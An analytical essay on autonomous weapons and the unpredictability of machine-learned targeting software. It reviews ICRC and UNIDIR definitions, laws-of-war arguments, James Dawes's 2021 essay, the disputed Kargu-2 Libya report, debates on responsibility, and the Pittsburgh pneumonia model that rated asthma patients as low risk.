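# Automated weapons and the unpredictability of learned systems: how military AI risk is argued about

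## What autonomous weapons and learned systems are, and what "unpredictable" means

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and shells. Since 2014 governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that make decisions by consensus. A CCW body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), drafts the text. Many people who want limits argue that people ought to be able to foresee what a weapon will do, but that more and more software gets its behaviour from training on data, and nobody can fully foresee what such software will do. How good this argument is depends a lot on what "unpredictable" means, because a system can be unpredictable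 in one sense of the word but not in another.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical review that draws on a meeting with engineers, defines an autonomous weapon as one that performs two "critical functions" without human intervention, selecting a target and attacking it, even if people control its other functions. The person who launches the weapon supplies a general target profile, such as radars of a certain type, but does not know the particular target or the exact time and place of the attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, by Altmann and Sauer, quotes a 2012 Pentagon directive with nearly the same wording, about weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human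 operator". The United Nations text of September 2026 also bases its definition on what a system is capable of doing.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside this definition because an operator picks the target and releases the weapon, even though software may handle the flying and navigation. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside it, though the distinction is less clear. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a trained recogniser that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If the recogniser only advises a guard, the guard checks the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. If it is part of an autonomous weapon, the mistake leads to an attack, possibly out of range of anyone who could call it off.

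The guard in that story does the job properly, but real operators often show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If operators always accept a system's advice, the system is not very different from an autonomous weapon. The hardware may also be the same. The ICRC notes that a software upgrade could make today's remotely controlled weapons autonomous. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, are close to the boundary between human-controlled and autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts write in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that a human operator still authorises the strikes of most existing models, against targets that the system has designated.

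Autonomy also has little to do with intelligence. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) defines autonomy as a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals, and intelligence as its ability to work out the best course of action. A weapon can be highly autonomous with almost no intelligence. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, while 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise a person. The autonomous weapons generally ran on simple rules written by a programmer. Arguments against learned software in weapons are therefore separate from arguments against autonomous weapons, and both apply to a weapon only if it is autonomous and uses learned software.

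### How a learned system gets its rule

An air-defence gun in automatic mode, for example, follows a written rule to fire if an incoming object moves within a certain range of speeds and along a certain kind of path. Anyone with access to the source code can work out which objects would make the gun fire.

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. For targeting, the most important kind is the classifier, which sorts inputs such as images into categories. Suppose a developer wants a classifier to sort pictures into tanks, trucks and everything else. The developer collects perhaps a million pictures and pays people to label them. The classifier is typically a neural network, which is a long series of multiplications and additions that depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the classifier's answers are worthless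 at first.

For each picture, the network computes a raw score for every category. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the raw scores into positive shares that add up to one. If the raw score of category *i* is *z*ᵢ, its share is *e* to the power *z*ᵢ, divided by the sum of the same expression over all categories. Raw scores of 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for neither give shares of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The training program then computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the share for the correct label. If the human label was "tank", the error is about 0.17, and it would be zero if the share were 100%. The program uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to make the error slightly smaller, then moves them all a little. It repeats this with more pictures, millions of times.

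Nobody writes down that tanks have turrets. The finished rule is the set of weights, and it uses whatever in the pictures helped reduce the error. If most of the tank pictures come from one muddy training ground, mud is useful evidence, and the training procedure doesn't penalise using it. This is confounding, a misleading statistical link between two things (mud and tanks) produced by a third (where the pictures were taken).

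Engineers call the 84.4% a confidence score. It is a share of a total that the formula always makes 100%, which is not the same as a measured chance of being right. A developer can check whether the two agree by taking all the test pictures with scores near 84% and counting the correct answers, but a good result applies only to pictures like those in the test. If the system is shown a kind of tractor that was not in its training data, it still divides 100% among tank, truck and neither, and it may assign most of that to "tank". The ICRC asks what a reading of "89% stop sign" would mean for predictability, and how anyone could be sure of having reached 99.9% when the figure is always an estimate. If an autonomous weapon relied on such scores, someone would have to choose the score above which it fires.

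Explainability is the extent to which people can find out why a system gave a particular output. It is low for a large network, even though engineers can print out every weight. Wood and Rebera distinguish two kinds of opacity. The first is practical, because there are too many weights and connections for a person to go through, and developers may retrain the system before reviewers have finished with the old version. The second is opacity in principle, because training determined part of the program and nobody can say which parts of the result came from the designers and which from patterns in the data. They hold that virtually every system trained on a large dataset is opaque in both ways, but allow that small models can be transparent.

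Developers usually stop training a classifier before they put it to use, and with fixed weights it will normally give the same answer to the same picture every time. But a camera in the field never takes the same picture twice, and *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output. Larger differences between the training data and the data a system meets in use are called distribution shift. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, Cummings (2017) called learned systems brittle because nobody can guarantee that they will recognise a scenario even slightly different from those they trained on. Cummings also cited recognisers that got 60–70% of images right across 1,000 categories. Newer networks passed that level long ago, but a better average score does not guarantee that a system will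 recognise a new scenario.

### Three senses of "unpredictable", and the ICRC's two

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes three kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs its task, given known inputs and conditions. Operational unpredictability is uncertainty about what the system will meet, and therefore do, in a changing environment that includes an opponent. Unpredictability of effects is uncertainty about the harm an attack will cause, which depends on both the system and its surroundings.

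A weapon can be technically predictable and never malfunction, yet still be unpredictable in its operation and effects. The ICRC describes a loitering weapon that always detects a particular radar signature, flies towards the source and explodes. This drone is highly predictable in the technical sense. Its operation is unpredictable because the person who launches it does not know which radar it will find, or where or when, since that depends on which radars the enemy switches on. Its effects are also unpredictable, because the radar may be in a desert or beside a block of flats.

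If the drone instead has a trained image recogniser and is set to look for armoured vehicles, its technical predictability drops, because nobody can list all the objects the recogniser will classify as armoured vehicles. But if the commander allows it to fly for only ten minutes, over open sea containing only an enemy landing fleet, the commander can still forecast the harm fairly well, even though the recogniser is just as opaque.

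The ICRC distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of predictability. In the broad sense, it means knowing the outcome of activating the weapon in a given situation. Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in this sense, because its surroundings trigger it at a time and place that the user does not know. In the narrow sense, predictability means knowing how the system carries out its task, and here machine learning adds a new problem. The broad sense roughly covers both operation and effects in Holland Michel's account. The narrow sense is close but not identical to technical predictability, since a network may perform very consistently in every test while nobody understands how. The ICRC treats reliability, meaning how often a system fails, as separate from both senses.

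The ICRC's other illustration is the anti-personnel landmine. A mine that explodes whenever more than a set weight presses on it is reliable, and how it works is well understood. Its user still doesn't know who will step on it or when. States banned these mines by treaty in 1997 because of what they did to civilians. That precedent seems to help the campaign for limits on autonomous weapons in general, but to complicate the narrower argument about learning, since the mines contained no software.

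Users can reduce broad unpredictability by restricting the weapon's task, area and running time. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives similar reasons for why older air-defence systems caused less alarm. These systems stay in one place with their users beside them, and they fire at simple target profiles, namely objects in the sky. Such restrictions don't reduce narrow unpredictability. They limit the damage a mistaken classification can do, but users still can't predict when the classifier will make one.

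### Why the law of armed conflict depends on foresight

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has three rules on attacks that matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out attacks to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians, and to call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

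The words "expected" and "anticipates" in the proportionality rule call for a forecast. A commander who cannot say what a weapon is likely to hit cannot estimate either the civilian harm or the military advantage that the rule compares, which is why the ICRC treats unpredictability as a legal matter as well as a technical one. The legal rules mostly concern a weapon's effects, and it is less settled whether they also cover the process inside it. The first of ten unresolved points listed in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) is whether an AI process whose outcome nobody can explain can count as discriminating. According to SIPRI (2023), states do seem to agree that existing law lets people use autonomous functions to support judgements such as proportionality, but only within limits. One reason participants in SIPRI's workshops gave for the limits was that some rules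 require judgements about context that nobody can translate into technical indicators.

Before adopting a weapon, a state also needs to know how it behaves so that a legal review can determine whether its use would be lawful. The ICRC points out that testers cannot try every input, or even tell what percentage of the possible outputs they have covered. Opponents would add to this problem in war by constantly trying to cause failures. Researchers have already fooled the image recognition used in self-driving cars into reading a stop sign as a speed limit by placing small stickers on it. Holland Michel made the strongest claim about unpredictability in 2021, when UNIDIR released a later study of data problems, calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Inevitable" seems right for any complex machine, but how wide the failures are and how far testers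 can foresee them will vary between systems.

### How much unpredictability is too much

No weapon is perfectly predictable, so a demand for predictability needs some idea of how much is enough. Wallach (2016) offered CCW delegates one in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. He starts from the usual measure of risk, the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. An autonomous machine gun and an autonomous ballistic missile might be equally likely to go wrong, but the missile is far more dangerous, so risk rises with the power of the munition. Wallach gives no formula for what states should tolerate, but his argument implies that if the acceptable risk stays fixed, the acceptable probability of misbehaviour has to fall as the munition gets more powerful.

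Some invented numbers show how steeply the acceptable error rate falls as weapons become more destructive. If a state accepts one unintended death per thousand uses of a weapon, and a typical machine gun error kills two people, errors may occur once in 2,000 uses. If a missile error kills 100,000, they may occur once in 100 million. By a statistical rule of thumb, the number of error-free trials needed to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below some level is about three divided by that level. The gun therefore needs 6,000 trials and the missile 300 million, under conditions that match real use. Wallach adds that every software fix can change behaviour and so requires another round of tests. The address therefore calls for a prohibition on autonomous launch of the most powerful munitions, especially nuclear ones. It also calls it "foolhardy" to deploy systems that can rewrite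 their own programming, and recommends a broad prohibition with perhaps a few exceptions.

The scale is useful, but munition power is a rough measure of consequences. A machine gun fired in a market can kill more civilians than a torpedo fired in mid-ocean. The number of weapons also matters, because ten thousand small drones with the same software will make the same mistake in the same circumstances. These correlated errors can add up to a disaster that no single drone could cause.

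### The argument in four premises

Some people accept most of the points above but deny that they support special limits on learned weapons. Wood and Rebera reply that soldiers with good judgement and minimal knowledge of how a system works can use it responsibly without understanding its internals, much like the commander who keeps the drone over open sea. This is harder in their own example of the recogniser, because users who do not know what mistakes are possible may not know which restrictions to set. In *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a speaker objected that "predictability" is itself open to interpretation and that focusing on it is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. The speaker added that engineers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours. If that is also true of learned systems,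 premise 2 below is doubtful for at least some weapons.

Advocates word the argument in many ways and often leave a step out. In full it runs:

1. Nobody can fully state the rule that a learned system applies, so nobody can list in advance the inputs on which it will go wrong.
2. War will present such a system with conditions that differ from its training and test data, partly because an opponent will arrange them, so good test results do not show that its errors in use will be rare or mild.
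3. In an autonomous weapon, an error in identifying a target becomes an attack with no person in between to stop it, and every copy of the software shares the error.
4. People may use a weapon only if they can foresee its effects well enough to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions.

The conclusion is that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that rely on learned systems to select and attack targets, or allow them only in uses whose effects people can foresee despite premises 1 to 3.

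## James Dawes's 2021 essay: the argument from shared errors and unexplained decisions

Most people who encounter this argument read a much shorter version in the press. James Dawes, a human rights specialist at Macalester College in Minnesota, made the argument in 2021 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. His essay first appeared on 29 September as *An autonomous robot may have already killed people*. He updated it in December as *UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban as nations pour billions* (2021), just after the CCW's five-yearly review conference ended without agreeing even to begin negotiating new rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed major military powers for that result. Several sites reprinted the essay, including the science site Phys.org, HipHopCanada and Common Dreams, which retitled it *Humanity's Final Arms Race*.

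Dawes lists four dangers. Autonomous weapons may attack the wrong people. Cheap ones may spread like the Kalashnikov rifle and reach terrorists. States may compete to build more devastating ones, some carrying chemical, biological or nuclear arms, and may go to war more often because they risk fewer of their own soldiers. Finally, if a weapon does something that would normally be a war crime, there may be nobody to punish.

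The two proliferation dangers don't depend on unpredictability. A cheap drone that always kills the right person would be more useful to a terrorist than an erratic one, whether its software was learned or written by hand. Dawes seems to think these dangers matter most. In June 2021 he told The New York Times, for *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, that misidentification was "the least of our worries" compared with an arms race. But he discusses misidentification first in the essay, and all his evidence about learned software concerns it.

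### The runaway gun and three civilian systems

Dawes doubts that an autonomous weapon could tell a hostile soldier from a 12-year-old with a toy gun, or insurgents retreating tactically from civilians running away. He accepts that people make such mistakes too, and some defenders of the weapons think machines may make fewer. Dawes compares the difference between human and machine error to the difference between mailing a letter and tweeting, because one targeting algorithm could control weapons across a whole continent.

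Dawes explains this with an image borrowed from Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons who titled the third part of his book *Army of None* "Runaway Gun". A runaway gun is a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger, until the ammunition runs out. The crew can still break the ammunition link or point the gun somewhere safe. Dawes writes that autonomous weapons, "by definition, have no such safeguard".

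That is too strong, because a weapon that doesn't need human intervention may still allow it. Defense One's 2015 article *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that fire automatically under human supervision, and a crew beside the launcher can switch such a system off. The image fits better when the weapon is far away, because a remote "kill switch" works only if the radio link is up and the software still responds to commands. Radio links can be jammed, which is one of the main reasons armed forces want autonomy.

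The image also doesn't quite fit small attack drones. A drone that explodes on its target can make only one mistake, so a runaway effect requires correlated errors across many drones. Defense One also described this kind of failure, comparing it to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when an automated stock trade interacted with high-frequency trading algorithms and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes.

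Dawes adds that an algorithm working as designed can still spread terrible errors through a population. He gives three civilian examples. A neural network designed for hospitals in Pittsburgh rated asthma as lowering the risk from pneumonia, Google's image recognition identified Black people as gorillas, and an Amazon tool for ranking job candidates systematically gave women negative scores. These examples are good evidence for premise 1, because nobody wrote a rule calling for these results. They are weaker evidence for premise 2, because Dawes doesn't trace any of them to a difference between training conditions and conditions in use.

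The essay also claims that when AI systems err, their makers "often don't know why" and so don't know how to correct them. The examples don't support this very well. Researchers did work out the pneumonia result, which arose because patients with asthma had received more intensive care and so died less often. A developer can also act on an error without fully explaining it, by retraining the system, restricting where people use it, or withdrawing it. Without an explanation, though, it is hard to know whether a fix has removed the cause or only the symptom somebody noticed. That is a serious problem for a weapon, but it is far from enough to support Dawes's conclusion that responsible development is "almost impossible to imagine".

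### What shared software does to the number of errors

The comparison with tweeting conflates the effect of carrying out more attacks with the effect of sharing software. If machines let an army carry out ten times as many attacks, it will make ten times as many mistakes at the same error rate, whatever software it uses.

If autonomous weapons carry out 1,000 engagements, each with a 1% chance of hitting the wrong target, the expected number of errors is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. This holds whether or not the weapons share software, because expected values add up even when errors are correlated.

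The spread around that average does change. Let *N* be the number of engagements, *p* the error rate, and *r* the correlation between errors in any two engagements, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. Each engagement has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of engagements adds a covariance of *r* times that amount. The total is:

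variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the variance. Here *Np*(1 − *p*) is 9.9, which gives these results:

| Correlation *r* | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Chance of no errors | Chance of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | about 65% | about 2.6% |
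| 1 | 10 | 99 | 99% | 1% |

The last two figures for *r* = 0.1 come from the beta-binomial, a standard model in which the error rate varies from one campaign to the next, because the variance alone doesn't determine them. In the bottom row, the army has a 99% chance of making no mistakes and a 1% chance of making 1,000. With unrelated errors, it can expect about ten, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million.

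Dawes is right that a shared algorithm makes a catastrophe more likely, although it doesn't by itself raise the average number of victims. How much more likely depends on *r*, the correlation between errors, and identical software doesn't make *r* equal to 1. Two copies err together only if they meet similar circumstances, such as the first snow of the winter or a new enemy uniform. Soldiers' errors are correlated too, since a false intelligence report or a bad order can mislead a whole brigade. Dawes doesn't estimate the correlation for software or soldiers.

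The harm also depends heavily on whether anyone can stop the attacks. Suppose the army sends its weapons out in batches of 50 and halts if a batch goes wrong. With *r* = 1, there is a 1% chance of 50 errors instead of 1,000, and the average number of errors falls from 10 to 0.5. In that case, perfectly correlated errors do less harm than unrelated ones, because the first batch exposes the fault. Defense One recommends something similar, "human circuit breakers" modelled on the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. This works only if someone quickly finds out who the weapons hit, which is doubtful for drones that fly without a data link.

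The calculation treats the 1% as fixed, but an enemy who discovers how to fool one copy can fool them all, and will try to do so as often as possible. Shared software can then raise the average number of errors as well as the spread. This seems a better reason for worry than the tweet comparison, and it relies on premise 2, which Dawes hardly discusses.

### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

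Dawes opens the essay by saying that autonomous weapons "may have killed human beings for the first time ever last year", which he attributes to a UN report on the Libyan civil war, United Nations (2021), written by a panel of experts. The few relevant sentences in its 548 pages describe how forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar retreated in 2020 from troops of the Turkish-backed Tripoli government. The weapon in question, the Kargu-2, is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. It can fly under manual control or steer itself.

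The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. This describes how the weapons were set up, but not whether any particular attack took place without a link.

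The panel does not attribute a death to a Kargu-2 in this passage. The next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but the sentence is about Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, which the panel describes as suffering casualties "even when used in a passive electro-optical role", a phrase that makes no sense applied to soldiers. A journalist at The Verge, whose article appears in a teaching case by Rešlová, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took the casualties to be Haftar's forces. Dawes's essay links to an NPR story, carried by WRVO (2021), which pointed out that the panel had not explicitly reported any killing by an autonomous weapon.

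It is also unclear how the panel could have known. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* reported that a footnote attributes the claim to a single confidential source. In the UN document, that footnote comes at the end of the paragraph, after a sentence about electronic jamming, so it may support the claim about the drones or only the one about jamming. The French military site Theatrum Belli, in *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, noted that the panel had worked mostly from a distance because of the war and the pandemic. It argued that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, nobody could tell that they were flying autonomously. Watching one would not have helped either. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same in autonomous mode as under manual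 control.

Kallenborn still thought the panel "heavily implies" an autonomous attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, and noted that howitzers and long-range missiles had been used in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. A Turkish official, Demir, denied the whole story. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he said that in the Turkish system the procedure for giving the final order to attack is entirely clear. Turkey had supplied the drones in breach of the arms embargo, so we would expect a denial whether or not the story was true.

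The case is even weaker as evidence about learned weapons. Bode and Watts record that the manufacturer, STM, has advertised the Kargu-2 as having machine learning algorithms for attacks on fixed and moving targets, but an advertisement doesn't establish what selected the targets in Libya. If the software followed simple rules, the event was not so new, since radar-seeking loitering munitions such as Israel's Harpy date from the 1980s. Kallenborn told The Verge that learning would matter because an image recogniser might mistake a child in the street for a soldier, whereas a child carries no powerful radar for a radar-seeking weapon to target.

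Dawes's "may have" is therefore fair, but the Libyan case gives his argument little support. Stronger reports appeared in 2026. In June a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, described a mid-2024 test in which ten drones killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) cautions that the claim comes from him and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. In August Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, summarised a New York Times report on a drone with an autonomous AI system that had killed three people in July. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

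### Whether anyone is guilty of an attack that nobody foresaw

The last danger Dawes describes is that the unpredictability of autonomous weapons makes it hard to hold anyone legally responsible for what they do. To convict a soldier for a weapon's actions, prosecutors would need to prove both a guilty act and a guilty mind. Dawes thinks a conviction would be difficult, and possibly unjust, because the weapons are "inherently unpredictable" and the soldier is too distant from what they do. He doesn't think shifting the blame to commanders or manufacturers would help either.

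In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes an older, philosophical version of this argument. He asks who could be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity. He argues that the designers made the system autonomous on purpose, so they don't control which choices it makes. The commander who sent it could not have foreseen or prevented the particular act. The machine caused the deaths, but it is not a moral agent that anyone could justly punish. Sparrow also holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

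*Who's to Blame (Part 5)* (Scherer, 2016) illustrates the problem with an invented case. A lieutenant in Sana'a who has lost several men to snipers orders an autonomous weapon to strike any sniper nest it detects. The same order has never caused trouble before, but this time the weapon fires a rocket-propelled grenade at a house with features similar to those of houses snipers often used in an earlier war in the Caucasus, and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the street would have realised that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor position for a sniper. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are guilty only if they knew this kind of violation was likely or had information that should have warned them of it. The lieutenant and the officers above him had seen only successful missions.

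Some of the difficulty arises because Scherer assumes that the weapon keeps learning in the field, so an officer would need to know what each unit had learned in its previous battles. If developers fix the weights before use, as they usually do, all copies have the same rule and testers can examine it once. Command responsibility may also be the wrong doctrine, because it deals with crimes by subordinates, and a weapon is not a subordinate. Officers who order an attack are directly responsible for it, including for their choice of weapon. *Meaningful human command* (2023) similarly argues that an autonomous weapon remains under the command of an identifiable person who is accountable for its behaviour.

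*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies to Sparrow's example of a commander whose weapon kills the wrong person. The commander chose to activate the weapon, and anyone who knows that a weapon will act on its own can foresee that it may make errors. Sparrow's argument requires the commander to have foreseen the particular act, but this reply requires only that the commander foresaw a risk of such acts. People normally judge each other by the looser standard. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even though the driver couldn't have known which child would run into the road. Kokhanovskyy's description of the Ukrainian test, in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, is an extreme case: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Someone who launches a weapon knowing this has foreseen the deaths,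 even without knowing who the victims will be.

This is awkward for Dawes, because if autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable and commanders know it, then launching one near civilians is reckless and someone is to blame after all. The reply is less convincing in Scherer's case, where the weapon had a good record. If the officers took reasonable precautions, the ten deaths were perhaps an accident, as they would be if a jammed fin had sent a guided bomb astray. People already accept that some deaths in war are nobody's crime, and Sparrow needs to explain why software should be different. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument outright and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Sparrow's own later work is also partly more favourable to them. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he argues that the ethical case for autonomous targeting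 is stronger than critics have acknowledged, at least in restricted settings.

Dawes's legal point is stronger than the philosophical one. Many war crimes require intent or knowledge, and international courts have not agreed on when recklessness is enough, so a commander could deserve blame and still be hard to convict. Prosecutors would also have less evidence. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons operating without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to establish what happened in an attack, let alone what the commander had reason to expect.

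## The pneumonia model that scored asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted software that would help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. One of their programs produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger for pneumonia patients, and a hospital that followed the rule might have sent high-risk patients home. Dawes, like many others, attributes the error to a neural network, but the researchers' own papers give a different account of which model went wrong and why.

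### The records and the models

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 hospitals in 23 American states in 1987 and 1988. Each record listed 46 findings from early in the stay, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and X-ray results. It also showed whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11% did. The researchers built the models from 9,847 randomly chosen records and tested them on the other 4,352.

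The models included logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each finding by a weight and adds up the results. They also included a neural network with about 600 weights and a rule learner, which searches the records for if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example of a rule that predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5. A doctor can read a rule like this and object to it, but the complete rule sets in the 1997 comparison averaged about 200 rules.

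Cooper and colleagues compared the models by taking the patients each one rated most likely to survive and counting how many had died. Of the roughly 30% of patients each model rated lowest risk, fewer than 1.5% had died. When the share of patients selected was between 10% and 60%, the models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other.

The network's reputation for much greater accuracy comes from a second dataset. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. They predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the bad outcome as higher risk than a random patient who didn't.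 The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used the same measure when they applied newer methods, including the additive models described below, to the earlier data on 14,199 inpatients.

| Model | AUC for death, 14,199 inpatients (2015 paper) | AUC for dire outcomes, 2,287 patients (2005 paper) |
|---|---|---|
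| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Rule learner | – | 0.851 |
| Neural network | – | 0.863 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | – |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | – |
| Additive model | 0.854 | – |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | – |

Caruana and colleagues quote scores of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. But logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 cases instead of 1,601, so part of the gap probably comes from one poor fit. The rule learner was only 0.012 behind the network, so choosing a model that doctors could read would have reduced accuracy very little.

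### Why asthma looked protective

Rich Caruana worked on the network as a graduate student. In his 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, he said the team asked its doctors about the asthma rule, and they thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients, possibly in intensive care, and this works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients. Researchers usually call this confounding, although treatment here is a step between asthma and survival, not a common cause of both.

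The doctors offered their explanation as an educated guess, but it has since been stated more firmly. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) attributes the pattern to a "hospital protocol" that gave asthma patients additional treatment. Caruana's accounts don't say how many asthma patients went to intensive care. Admission to hospital can't be the whole explanation, because the additive model found the same pattern among the 14,199 patients, who were all inpatients. Doctors may also have admitted asthma patients with mild pneumonia whom they would have sent home without asthma, which would lower the group's death rate even if the extra care did nothing. In both explanations, the pattern comes from doctors' decisions and not from any benefit of asthma.

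Suppose, in a made-up example, that 5% of asthma patients die if they get intensive care and 20% die without it, while 10% of other patients die. If all 1,000 asthma patients in the records got intensive care, 50 of them died. A model trained on these records gives asthma patients a 5% risk of death and ranks them as safer than everyone else. If a hospital therefore stops giving them intensive care, 200 of the next 1,000 asthma patients die instead of 50.

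The pattern doesn't require every asthma patient to get intensive care. If a share *s* of them get it, the death rate among all asthma patients is 20% − 15% × *s*, which is below 10% when *s* is more than two-thirds.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same kind of care, so a model that rated asthma patients as low risk would score better than one that rated them as high risk. Its predictions were accurate for patients who get the usual treatment but misleading as a guide to who could safely go without it. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes this as a mismatch between what the developers wanted to predict, each patient's risk if everyone received the same quality of care, and what they trained the model on, deaths under care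 that varied. Caruana points out that the same model would suit an insurance company, which only needs to know how many patients will die under existing practice.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this kind of risk in 1997, writing that using their models for admissions meant assuming that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This is probably false for asthma patients. Sending patients home at random to find out would be unethical, so the paper suggested giving the software to randomly chosen doctors and comparing how their patients fared. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues more generally that evaluators should measure how predictions change decisions, not only how accurate they are. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that Amsterdam and colleagues also called for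 validating medical models on whether they improve patients' health.

Retraining the model on newer records would not fix the problem. In the invented example, the records from after the change would show 20% of asthma patients dying, so the retrained model would send asthma patients back to intensive care. The records after that would make asthma look low-risk again.

### The network that no hospital used

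The rule learner revealed the pattern of scoring asthma patients as low risk. Nobody reported seeing the neural network make this mistake, and it was never used to decide anyone's treatment. Caruana says only that the team was "pretty sure" the network had learned the same pattern from the same data. That seems a reasonable inference, because logistic regression had learned it too.

With logistic regression, the team could correct the problem by changing one weight. Caruana and colleagues also knew of ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at lower risk than they were. The team decided to continue only with models it could read. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with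 Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) also gave doctors a readable rule, which sorts patients into five risk classes. Fine, Auble and colleagues derived it from data on 14,199 inpatients, who seem to be the same patients that Caruana's team studied.

Two decades later, the additive model showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The rule learner had not produced rules about these, and the original team had missed them, even though it had already found one dangerous pattern and was worried about others. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care is the cause here too, but they say it needs further investigation. The team's failure to find these patterns is the case's best evidence for premise 1, that nobody can list in advance where a learned system will go wrong.

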